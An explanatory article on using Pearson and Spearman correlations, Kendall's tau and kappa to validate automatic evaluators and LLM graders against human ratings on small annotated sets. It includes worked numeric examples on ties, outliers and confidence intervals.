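# Spearman and Pearson correlation for checking automatic evaluators against human ratings on small annotated sets

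## How automatic evaluators are checked against human ratings

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores the output of other software in place of a person. Older evaluators are formulas. BLEU, from 2002, scores a machine translation by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. Most newer evaluators are large language models, which return a score or label when a developer prompts them with an output and instructions. These are called LLM graders, or "LLM judges" in many papers.

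Researchers cannot know in advance whether an automatic evaluator's scores resemble the ones people would give, so they ask people to score some of the same outputs and compute how closely the two sets of scores move together. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe this comparison as widely accepted practice in *Beyond Correlation*, but go on to criticise it. The result is usually a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, and most often Pearson's r or Spearman's rho. If a grader correlates with human ratings at 0.66, how far to trust thousands of further scores that no person has checked depends on which coefficient was used, what kind of scores went into it and how many items people rated.

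### From outputs to a coefficient

*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) describes the procedure for older evaluators, in which researchers collect outputs from a range of systems, have people judge them, run the evaluator on the same outputs, and correlate the two sets of scores. LLM graders add a rubric that describes what earns each score.

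*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a paper on rhetorical style in language models, used a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to score the quality of analogies. It checked the model against human ratings on a set of typical size, with 90 outputs covering 30 concepts under three experimental conditions each. Fifteen people recruited through the online service Prolific scored these outputs with the same rubric as the model, without knowing which condition had produced each one. They returned 1,318 of a possible 1,350 ratings. The Spearman correlation between the average human rating for each output and the model's score was 0.663.

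Averaging fifteen ratings of one output gives that output a steadier score but does not add outputs, so the number of items, n, is 90 and not 1,318. Even 90 slightly overstates the number of independent items, since each concept appears three times.

An evaluator's correlation with human ratings also depends on which outputs are in the sample. Wei notes that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgment on rule-based translation systems. Leaving those systems out of a study raised BLEU's correlation. Wei advises mixing weak baselines with strong systems of different designs.

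The items that people have scored form the annotated set, and it is nearly always a small fraction of what the grader will go on to score. The research organisation RAND puts the reason plainly: expert human grading is slow and costs a lot. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed 20 graduate-level researchers as they compared pairs of answers. One comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of clearly different ability, and 10.4 minutes when a single strong model had written both. They also estimated the price of a full run of their benchmark, 19,500 comparisons. A language model would need less than an hour and less than $7, and people would need about $81,981 and 100 days. (Those are 24-hour days. For one person working eight hours a day, the same reading comes to about 300.)

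Annotated sets tend to have tens of items. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases for *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark on drafting appeal judgments. Experts scored 72 reports for *DRBench Pro* (2026), which tests AI research agents. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 domain experts rated ten items on four dimensions, which the paper treats as 40 observations. Larger sets, such as the 432 samples in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), are the exception in this group.

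### Kinds of score

Some rubrics use yes-or-no ratings, such as whether the answer cited a source. Others use grades from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. These grades are ordinal, meaning a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 is not known to equal the step from 1 to 2. Formulas like BLEU produce continuous scores, which can take any value in a range, and an average over many raters is nearly continuous.

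Which statistic researchers report depends largely on the kind of score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 recent papers and found rank correlations used with graded or continuous scores, and accuracy or Cohen's kappa used with yes/no labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) uses several statistics on one set of 80 annotated cases. It reports kappa for yes/no measures, a weighted kappa that penalises near misses less than large disagreements for its one ordinal measure, and Spearman's rho with the average size of the error for continuous measures.

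The numeric range of the rating scale affects how closely language models' ratings agree with people's. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three ranges and found the closest agreement on 0–5.

### Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

In 1896 the statistician Karl Pearson, in *Mathematical Contributions to the Theory of Evolution*, set out to measure how strongly children take after their parents. He credited Auguste Bravais with the fundamental theorems, from half a century earlier, and Francis Galton with the idea of applying them to heredity. His own contribution was to show which way of calculating the coefficient was best. In modern notation, with x for the human score of an item, y for the evaluator's score, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, it is

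r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator is the covariance and the denominator is the product of the two standard deviations. Both are multiplied by n, which cancels. The covariance grows when items that people score above average also get above-average scores from the evaluator. Dividing by the standard deviations removes the units. The coefficient is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no straight-line trend. Pearson applied it to the heights of about 200 families, got 0.396 for fathers and sons, and warned that 200 families were too few for definite conclusions in several of his comparisons.

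Spearman's rho is Pearson's formula with each score replaced by its rank, 1 for the lowest, 2 for the next and so on. The psychologist Charles Spearman discussed ranks in his 1904 paper "The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things". Rho is 1 whenever the two sets of scores are in the same order, whatever the distances between scores. Papers sometimes confuse the two coefficients. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making* lists Pearson's r among "rank-order correlation statistics", but Pearson's r uses the scores themselves.

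Invented scores for five outputs, on a scale of 1 to 10, show the arithmetic.

| Output | Human score | Grader score | Human rank | Grader rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Both columns of scores average 5. The human scores differ from that average by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and the grader's scores differ from it by −2, −3, 0, 1 and 4. Multiplying each pair of differences gives 6, 3, 0, 1 and 12, which add up to 22. The squared differences add up to 20 for the human scores and 30 for the grader's. So Pearson's r = 22 / √(20 × 30) = 22 / 24.49 = 0.898.

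Spearman's rho uses the ranks, which average 3 in each column. Multiplying each item's two distances from 3 gives 2, 2, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 9. The squared distances add up to 10 in each column, so rho = 9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9.

The Pearson and Spearman coefficients are nearly equal here because the scores are fairly evenly spaced, so the ranks are almost a rescaled copy of the scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* also found similar values on its 432 samples, 0.87 for Pearson and 0.86 for Spearman. Uneven spacing or a single extreme item can make the two coefficients differ more.

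Kendall's tau, introduced in 1938, is the share of item pairs that the evaluator and the human raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five outputs make ten pairs, and only A and B are reversed, so tau = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Tau is usually lower than rho on the same scores. In *DRBench Pro*, averages across three dimensions of quality were 0.696 to 0.751 for tau and 0.777 to 0.833 for rho, so a tau of 0.7 in one paper can reflect as much agreement as a rho of 0.8 in another.

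Which coefficient a paper reports depends partly on custom. Wei records that machine-translation researchers had been settling on Pearson because they considered it more sensitive than rank measures and could test whether one evaluator's r was higher than another's. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compared 13 medical studies, of which ten reported Pearson and three reported Spearman.

### Ties

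Two items with the same score are tied, and ties are unavoidable on coarse scales. If people grade 100 items from 1 to 5, at least one grade must go to 20 or more items, as Elangovan and colleagues point out. Tied items conventionally get the average of the ranks they occupy. With 20 items on each grade, the 100 items would have only five distinct ranks: 10.5, 30.5, 50.5, 70.5 and 90.5.

Textbooks often give a quicker formula for rho, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks:

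rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For the five outputs above, Σd² = 2 and the shortcut formula gives the correct value, 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties, so tied grades need Pearson's formula applied to the ranks. If people grade five outputs 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and the grader gives them 4, 3, 4, 4, 5, the human ranks are 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 and the grader's are 3, 1, 3, 3, 5. Pearson's formula on these ranks gives 0.5, while the shortcut gives 0.6.

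Yes/no labels are the extreme case of tied data. When the evaluator and the human raters both use them, Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and tau-b (the version of tau that corrects for ties) are equal, so reporting all three adds no information. Rao and Callison-Burch explain why. If six items get a no and four get a yes, every no has rank 3.5 and every yes has rank 8.5. These ranks are the labels 0 and 1 stretched and shifted, which does not change r, so rho equals r. The equality generally fails with a third label, such as "cannot assess" coded as one half.

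### Single outputs and whole systems

The correlations described so far are item-level (segment-level in translation research), meaning that each output is one point. Researchers can also average the human scores and the evaluator's scores for each system, then correlate the averages. This system-level correlation can be very different from the item-level one. Wei reports that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgment was above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 at the segment level.

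Averaging is part of the reason, since random errors on single sentences mostly cancel over a whole test set. Wei also sorted Chinese-to-English translations into thirds by human score, and found that BLEU's scores for the bad and middle thirds overlapped heavily, while the good third stood out. Such an evaluator can rank systems by how often they translate well but still be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is bad or passable. The system-level figure is therefore the relevant one for choosing between two systems, while filtering individual answers requires the item-level figure.

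The level at which the correlation is computed also changes n. The 72 reports in *DRBench Pro* come from six agents, so a system-level correlation on the same data would have only six data points. Wei recommends at least five systems.

Rubrics with several criteria raise a similar pooling problem. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which the grader's kappa is 0.9 on an easy criterion and 0.2 on a hard one that is seldom met. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. They ask authors who report a single number to state the level at which they computed it.

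### Correlation and absolute agreement

Suppose a second grader scores the five outputs in the table as 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, each two points above the human rating. Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are all exactly 1, yet the grader never gives the same score as people. If 6 is the pass mark, people pass two outputs and the grader passes four. They agree on pass or fail for three of the five outputs, and Cohen's kappa for those decisions is only 0.29.

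A constant offset between grader and people is harmless for ranking systems, because it moves them all equally, but it is a serious fault when deciding which answers are good enough to release. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, reports the mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between grader and people) for this reason, and also reports kappa for the pass/fail decision. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports r and rho together with the mean signed difference, which would show the two-point offset in the example above.

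When almost every output deserves a 4, an evaluator that nearly always answers 4 will match people most of the time, but its correlation with them may be low because it depends on the few remaining items. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental-hygiene coach, warns that a low Spearman value on near-constant scores may reflect a ceiling in the scores rather than poor judgment. High agreement can also be misleading. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an evaluator that answers no to all 100 items when ten deserve a yes. It matches people on 90 items, but its kappa is 0 and its correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of its answers, which is zero.

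The formulas for statistics that combine correlation and agreement need careful checking. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for data-visualisation agents, reports checking its grader's total scores with an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which should fall when one rater is consistently harsher. But the formula it prints has no term for differences between the raters' averages, so it measures consistency instead. For the grader that scores two points high, this formula gives 1, while the absolute-agreement version gives 0.71.

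## Why Pearson and Spearman can disagree on the same scores

On many data sets the two coefficients barely differ. The textbook case is the bivariate normal distribution, in which each set of scores follows a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line with bell-shaped scatter around it. For this case de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, give the exact link between the two values in an unlimited sample:

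rho = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2)

If evaluator scores and human ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution, a population Pearson correlation of 0.33 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.317. The two differ by at most 0.018, at r = 0.594.

The formula comes from comparing three randomly chosen items. One comparison is between the first and second items on the human scores, and the other is between the first and third on the grader's scores. Rho is three times the difference between the probability that these comparisons go the same way and the probability that they go opposite ways. On normal data, the two score differences have correlation r/2 because the comparisons share only one item. Two normal variables with correlation c have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π. Kendall's tau compares the same two items on both scales, so the score differences have correlation r and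 tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r), which is 0.21 at r = 0.33.

Pearson and Spearman can nearly agree on real data. Among 1.9 million people who filled in a personality questionnaire, de Winter and colleagues found that answers to "is talkative" and "is outgoing, sociable" correlated at 0.597 by Pearson and 0.595 by Spearman. Among 9,077 drivers, most of whom said they never or hardly ever broke the rules, answers to two questions about speeding correlated at 0.511 by Pearson and 0.475 by Spearman. A gap of 0.1 or more in a validation study is therefore a sign of some particular feature of the scores or, when people have rated only a few items, possibly of chance.

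### One extreme item

Suppose people and a grader score eight outputs from 1 to 10. The scores are invented. Seven outputs are poor and one is excellent.

| Output | Human score | Grader score | Human rank | Grader rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| F | 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| G | 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
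| H | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Both columns of scores average 3. Multiplying each output's two differences from 3 gives 2, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 42, which add up to 47. The squared differences add up to 60 for the human ratings and 44 for the grader, so Pearson's r = 47 / √(60 × 44) = 0.915. Output H accounts for 42 of the 47.

The ranks average 4.5 in each column. Multiplying each output's two distances from 4.5 gives 3, −6, 1.75, −1, 0.5, −2, −2 and 12.25, which add up to 6.5. The squared distances add up to 39 and 36.5, so rho = 6.5 / √(39 × 36.5) = 0.17. Without output H, r is −0.30 and rho is −0.32. The grader therefore tends slightly to rank the seven poor outputs in the opposite order from the human, and the high Pearson value is due to output H alone.

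Rho is less affected because the top item has rank 8 however far ahead it is. If both scores for H were 4, rho would still be 0.17, while r would fall to 0.34. The size of the effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Take a set of items on which human and grader scores are unrelated, so that both coefficients are 0, and add one item that lies z standard deviations above the others on both scales. With n items in all, counting the new one, and no ties,

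r = z² / (n + z²) and rho = 3 / (n + 1)

Suppose 30 items have uncorrelated human and evaluator scores, and we add one item that lies z standard deviations above the mean of the others on both. At z = 5, r is 0.45 and rho is 0.09. As z grows, r approaches 1 and rho stays the same. Coarse rating scales easily produce outliers five or more standard deviations from the mean. If half the outputs get a 4 and half get a 5, an output with a 1 lies seven standard deviations below their mean.

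A single outlier distorts r less when there are more items, but it can still have an effect. De Winter and colleagues drew 200 points with r = 0.231 and rho = 0.222, then added one more point, trying every position up to five standard deviations from the centre. Depending on that position, r ranged from 0.100 to 0.312, while rho ranged only from 0.204 to 0.233. When they started with one outlier that had a very high score on one variable and a very low score on the other, adding a second point left r between −0.003 and 0.191, still below the original 0.231.

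*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives a similar example for machine translation, in which adding one point raised r to 0.99 but Kendall's tau only to 0.82. The paper also cites earlier work on outliers in real translation benchmarks.

A high r that depends on one item is not necessarily wrong. The grader did score the excellent answer highly, and that may be all that matters to a developer who wants to find rare excellent answers. But the evidence that the grader can find them comes from one answer, however large n is.

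### A curved relation

Suppose people score six outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an evaluator with an open-ended scale scores them 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The order is the same, so Spearman's rho is 1. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 17.5 for the human scores and 703.5 for the evaluator's, and the products of the paired deviations sum to 100.5, so Pearson's r = 100.5 / √(17.5 × 703.5) = 0.91. If the same pattern continues to ten outputs, r falls to 0.80 and rho is still 1.

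Deutsch and colleagues plotted two invented evaluators against the same human scores. One was noisy but followed a straight line overall. The other ranked every item in the same order as the humans, but its scores followed a steep curve. Pearson's r was much higher for the noisy evaluator, and Kendall's tau was much higher for the curved one. Spearman's rho was high for both, which is why they call it a compromise.

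A curved relationship between the evaluator's scores and human ratings does no harm when the evaluator is only used to rank single outputs. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the six scores removes the curve, giving 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and r becomes 1. The curve does matter if someone averages the raw scores. If one system produced the outputs that people scored 1 and 6, and another produced the ones they scored 4 and 5, people prefer the second system, by 4.5 to 3.5. The evaluator's averages are 16.5 for the first system and 12 for the second, so it ranks the first higher, despite a rho of 1 on the single outputs. A perfect rank correlation between items therefore does not guarantee the right order between systems, and the lower r is a useful warning here.

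### Items that are nearly equal

Suppose a hundred people rate each of eight outputs from 1 to 5. The two bad outputs average 1 and 2, and the six good ones average 4.01, 4.02, 4.03, 4.04, 4.05 and 4.06. The automatic evaluator also gives the bad outputs 1 and 2, but it gives the good ones the same six scores in reverse order, from 4.06 down to 4.01.

The grader's scores are never more than 0.05 from the human ratings, and r is above 0.999. But people rank the six good outputs 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, while the grader ranks them 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The squared rank differences add up to 70, so rho = 1 − (6 × 70) / (8 × 63) = 0.17.

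Rho is the same as in the example with output H, where it was the more informative figure, but here it is the misleading one because converting scores to ranks turns a difference of 0.01 between neighbours into a full step, as large as the step between 1 and 2. Nobody could say which of the six outputs is better, and their order in the human ratings would probably change with another hundred raters.

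Rounding the scores is a simple way to check whether this is happening. After rounding to whole numbers, the six good outputs are tied at 4 in both columns, and r and rho are both 1. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, used this check to compare language models' word ratings with human ratings of thousands of English words on thirteen features, such as how concrete a word is or how strongly people associate it with taste. They computed both coefficients on the original values and on values rounded to the nearest whole number, reasoning that the difference between ratings of 1.01 and 1.02 has no psychological meaning. Rounding mostly made little difference. They conclude that where it does change a coefficient considerably, much of the original agreement came from differences too small for people to notice.

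Rounding can also exaggerate small differences, since 3.49 and 3.51 end up a full point apart, so it is better as a check than as a standard step.

### Ties and scores bunched at one value

Coarse human grades limit how high Spearman's rho can go. Suppose people give five of ten outputs a 4 and the other five a 5, while the evaluator gives ten different scores and places every 5 above every 4. The evaluator never reverses the human order, but rho is only 0.87. The tied human grades produce only two ranks, 3 and 8, while the evaluator's ranks run from 1 to 10, so the two sets of ranks cannot match.

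The limit on rho falls further when most of the human ratings are the same. If people give nine outputs a 5 and one a 1, the highest possible rho for an evaluator without ties is 0.52. Pearson's r has no such limit in this case, because it depends on the evaluator's actual scores rather than their ranks. If the evaluator gives the bad output a 1 and spreads the other nine evenly from 4.1 to 4.9, r is 0.97.

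Ties can also make Pearson and Spearman disagree about which of two evaluators is better. Deutsch and colleagues use six items with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One evaluator gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which keeps all the ties but reverses one pair. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which orders every pair correctly where the human scores differ but separates the four tied items. Pearson is higher for the second evaluator (0.83 against 0.71), while Spearman is higher for the first (0.92 against 0.85).

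| Evaluator | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises ties, reverses one pair | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Invents differences between tied items | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The evaluator in the second row has the higher Pearson correlation, the one in the first row has the higher Spearman correlation, and their tau-b values are practically equal. Deutsch and colleagues propose measuring the share of pairs on which the evaluator and people agree, including pairs that both score as ties. By this measure, the first evaluator gets 0.93 and the second 0.60. Whether this ranking is right depends on whether the human ties are real. The ties in their translation data are fairly trustworthy, because expert translators had counted errors and many translations had none. On a 1-to-5 scale, two answers rated 4 may differ noticeably in quality, and an evaluator that separates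 them may be detecting a difference the scale is too coarse to record.

Ties are common in current data. In the 2022 translation benchmark that Deutsch and colleagues studied, human raters gave equal scores to 42–53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence. An evaluator that prompts GPT-4 for a score produced ties in 47–70% of pairs. Two evaluators trained to predict a continuous score produced ties in at most 1.3%.

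LLM graders tend to bunch their scores. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) warn that a model given no examples may squeeze its ratings into a narrow range, such as 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. They also report that GPT-4o tended to give whole numbers even after they told it that it could use decimals and trained it further on ratings that contained them. Their remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the score becomes 4.3 instead of 4. This breaks ties, which may help rho, but it also creates small differences that rounding would remove, so it is worth computing both coefficients with and without the averaging.

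When an evaluator gives every item in a group the same score, the correlation for that group is undefined. Researchers who average correlations over many groups usually drop such groups, and Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can inflate results. They sorted a continuous evaluator's scores into a few equal-width buckets, which made the scores constant in many of the groups that were hard to rank. With those groups dropped, the average tau-b rose by a large margin although the evaluator had not improved. Averages of Pearson's r and Spearman's rho can be inflated in the same way.

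### Reading the gap

In their study of word features, Conde and colleagues interpret the gap between the two coefficients. A Pearson value higher than the Spearman value suggests that people and the model agree about the items far from the bulk of the scores. A higher Spearman value suggests that they agree on small differences within the bulk, while the extremes deviate.

Their ratings for taste and smell illustrate the first pattern. Few English words have much to do with either sense, so nearly all ratings are close to zero, and the order of words near zero is mostly noise. Pearson's r was considerably higher than rho for these two features, while the two coefficients generally agreed for the others.

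A failure on a single prominent item has the opposite effect. For the taste rating of "lemon", people averaged 4.45 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the model Gemma-2-9B gave 0.01. Suppose people score eight answers 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72 and 100, and a grader matches the first seven exactly but cannot read the last answer and gives it a default score of 10. Rho is 0.33 and r is −0.87. Neither figure describes the grader well, because it works on every answer except one. The remedy is to fix the fault that produced the 10, which someone will find only by looking at the individual scores.

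*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) includes an example of r above rho. The paper describes an AI system that examined 247 operating systems students on programs they had submitted. A language model scored the quality of the code, and the course's automatic tests ran the same programs and scored the results. For the 162 students in the analysis of the second exercise, the Pearson correlation between the two scores was +0.236 and the Spearman correlation was +0.017. Both scores came from software, but the correlations are calculated the same way when an automatic evaluator is compared with human ratings.

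The test scores were bunched at the top, with a median of 100, a low of 76 and only seven distinct values. Sarne and colleagues attribute the Pearson figure to a few low scores. Given their published mean of 99.12 and standard deviation of 2.31, the student who scored 76 lies ten standard deviations below the mean and accounts for about 62% of the total squared distance from it. The Pearson figure therefore depends largely on how good that one student's code was.

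The rank correlation is not much more informative, because most students are tied at 100 and so share a rank. Sarne and colleagues also say this, and they chose rank correlations for their main results because these are more robust to extreme values and to bunching near the top of a scale. The data are not enough to conclude that the two scores are weakly related, as +0.236 alone might suggest, or unrelated, as +0.017 alone might suggest. In the same study, Pearson and Spearman gave similar correlations between oral exam scores and students' grade averages, which both vary more, on all three exercises: 0.329, 0.426 and 0.411 by Pearson and 0.330, 0.392 and 0.419 by Spearman.

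*Effects of Influential Points and Sample Size on the Selection and Replicability* (2022), a study of regression modelling, treats a large gap between the two coefficients as a possible sign of outliers or a curved relation. Bunched scores and near-equal items can also produce a gap, and on small sets one or two items may cause it. In *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, the main grader's scores correlated with the average of three reviewers at 0.76 by both coefficients on 30 solutions written by people. On 15 solutions written by language models, the correlation was 0.64 by Pearson and 0.49 by Spearman. With 15 points, plotting the scores is quicker than theorising about the difference. Recomputing both coefficients without the most extreme item shows whether that item is responsible.

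### Yes/no labels, phi and kappa

Pearson's r and Spearman's rho are equal when both people and the grader give only yes or no, as the rank argument from Rao and Callison-Burch implies. Two possible scores have only one distance between them, so none of the causes above can operate, because there is no extreme item, no curve and no small difference to count in full. The same number is also called the phi coefficient, an old measure for tables of two categories, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which machine-learning researchers use for classifiers.

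An invented set of 100 answers shows the algebra.

| | Grader: yes | Grader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: yes | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| People: no | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

On yes/no labels Pearson's formula simplifies to the product of the two cells where people and grader agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

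phi = (25 × 45 − 25 × 5) / √(30 × 70 × 50 × 50) = 1000 / 2291 = 0.44

Kendall's tau-b gives the same fraction by counting pairs of answers. People and the grader order a pair the same way when both say yes to one answer and no to the other, which happens in 25 × 45 = 1,125 pairs. They order it in opposite ways when people say yes only to one answer and the grader says yes only to the other, which happens in 25 × 5 = 125 pairs. People give the two answers different labels in 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs, and the grader does so in 50 × 50 = 2,500. So tau-b = (1,125 − 125) / √(2,100 × 2,500), which is again 1,000 / 2,291.

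Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting only one of these coefficients, because several equal values look like independent confirmations. Cohen's kappa does add something. Its usual form compares the observed agreement, here 70%, with the agreement expected by chance from the totals, here 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 50%. Kappa is the achieved share of the possible improvement, (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Rearranged, it has the same numerator as phi:

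kappa = 1000 / [(30 × 50 + 70 × 50) / 2] = 1000 / 2500 = 0.40

The denominator of kappa is the ordinary average of 1,500 and 3,500, and the denominator of phi is their geometric mean, √(1,500 × 3,500) = 2,291. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. Kappa and phi are equal only when the grader's rate of yes labels matches the human rate, or when both are zero.

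Rao and Callison-Burch use the gap between phi and kappa to measure how far the grader's yes rate is from the human one. This gap is not very sensitive. In the table, the grader marks 50 answers yes and people mark 30, which is a large difference in practice, but kappa is only 0.04 lower than phi. Comparing 50 with 30 directly is more informative.

Phi and kappa also don't show the direction of the error. Both would stay the same if people and the grader swapped places in the table, so that people said yes to 50 answers and the grader to 30. In the original table, the grader gives a yes to 25 of the 30 answers that deserve one, but half of its 50 yeses are wrong. After the swap, 25 of its 30 yeses are right, but it misses half of the 50 answers that deserve one. This difference matters a great deal to a team that uses the grader to block unsafe answers, and only the four cells, or precision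 and recall calculated from them, show it.

When "cannot assess" is a third label coded as one half, r and rho usually differ again, because the average ranks of the three labels are evenly spaced only when yes and no are equally common. Kappa then depends on how the researcher handles the third label. In an example by Rao and Callison-Burch with 100 judgments, kappa is 0.42 when every item that either side labeled "cannot assess" is dropped, 0.39 when "cannot assess" counts as a no, and 0.37 when the three labels are kept separate.

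### What neither coefficient detects

Adding a constant to all of a grader's scores or multiplying them by a positive number does not change Pearson's r. Spearman's rho does not change under any transformation that preserves order. The grader in the previous section that scored two points too high therefore had perfect correlations, and a grader that compresses the scale can too. If people give five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the grader gives them 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, both r and rho are 1. But with a pass mark of 4, people pass two answers and the grader passes one.

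A weighted kappa with quadratic weights, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, does detect both faults. For whole-number scores it equals

2 × covariance / [variance of human scores + variance of grader scores + (difference between the averages)²]

On yes/no labels the same formula gives the ordinary kappa, which is again 0.40 for the table above. The formula differs from r only in its denominator, which makes the result smaller when the two sets of scores differ in spread or average. Suppose people score three answers 2, 3 and 4, and the grader's scores are more spread out, at 1, 3 and 5. Both correlations are 1, but the weighted kappa is 0.80. If people give 1, 2 and 3 and the grader scores each answer two points higher, both correlations are again 1, but the weighted kappa is 0.25.

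The mean signed difference would reveal the second grader's errors but not the first's, because −1, 0 and +1 cancel out. This is a reason to report the mean absolute error as well, as *M-GATE* does.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) pairs rho with a quadratic weighted kappa to catch graders that are consistently harsh or lenient. It also warns that a grader can have a small average error and still fail to tell good work from poor.

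A kappa below rho alone doesn't establish bias, though. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports a rho of 0.50–0.62 and a kappa of 0.34–0.44 between human and model ratings, and concludes that models and people tend to rank items similarly without always giving the same rating. But ordinary kappa treats a rating one step off as a complete miss. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, has a version for ordered grades that penalises near misses less. Agreement on that measure was 0.49–0.60, almost the same as rho. Near misses therefore seem to explain most of the gap, and a systematic shift would have lowered the ordinal alpha too.

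*BenGER* has a clearer case of bias. Six LLM graders scored the same answers from 12 systems. Five of them produced system rankings that had Spearman correlations of 0.92–0.97 with the ranking from the main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, but the share of answers that passed ranged from 58% to 88% depending on the grader. On the 15 machine-written solutions that people had also graded, Gemini-3.1-Pro graded 18 points out of 100 above the reviewers' average, while GPT-5.4-mini was within half a point of it.

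The gap between Gemini's score and the reviewers' average also varied less across solutions, with a standard deviation of 8 points against 16 for GPT-5.4-mini. A steady offset is easy to subtract, so Gemini, the more lenient grader, might be the better one after correction. But its offset was only 7 points on the 30 solutions written by people, so a correction estimated on those would leave most of the error on machine-written answers.

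## What a correlation of 0.33 means on a small sample

Suppose people and an automatic evaluator score the same 40 outputs, and the correlation is 0.33. A plot of the scores shows no outliers, curve or large groups of tied scores, so Pearson's r and Spearman's rho are both close to that value. The evaluator may be poor, the human ratings may be inconsistent, the 40 outputs may all be about equally good, or the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, and each explanation needs a different remedy.

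### The interval around 0.33

Another 40 outputs from the same source would give a different correlation. A 95% confidence interval is computed so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals contain the true value, which here is the correlation over an unlimited supply of similar outputs.

The usual method comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. When the true correlation is high, sample values of r are lopsided around it, because they can fall a long way below it but cannot exceed 1. Fisher's transformation removes most of the lopsidedness by stretching the scale near its ends:

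z = artanh(r) = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On normal data, Fisher's z = arctanh(r) is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. For r = 0.33, z is 0.343. With n = 40, the standard error is 1/√37 = 0.164, so the 95% interval for z is 0.343 ± 0.322 (1.96 standard errors), or 0.021 to 0.665. Converting back with r = tanh(z) gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.58 for the correlation.

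For Spearman's rho, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, replace the variance 1/(n − 3) with (1 + rho²/2)/(n − 3). At 0.33 this widens the interval for z by just under 3%. Calculated from the two formulas, the 95% intervals around an observed 0.33 are:

| Items | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.38 to 0.79 | −0.40 to 0.80 |
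| 20 | −0.13 to 0.67 | −0.14 to 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.01 to 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.14 to 0.49 | 0.14 to 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.43 |

With ten items, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a grader that tends to rank outputs backwards and with one that ranks them well. The width of the confidence interval depends heavily on the number of items and hardly at all on the choice between Pearson and Spearman. Halving the width takes about four times as many items.

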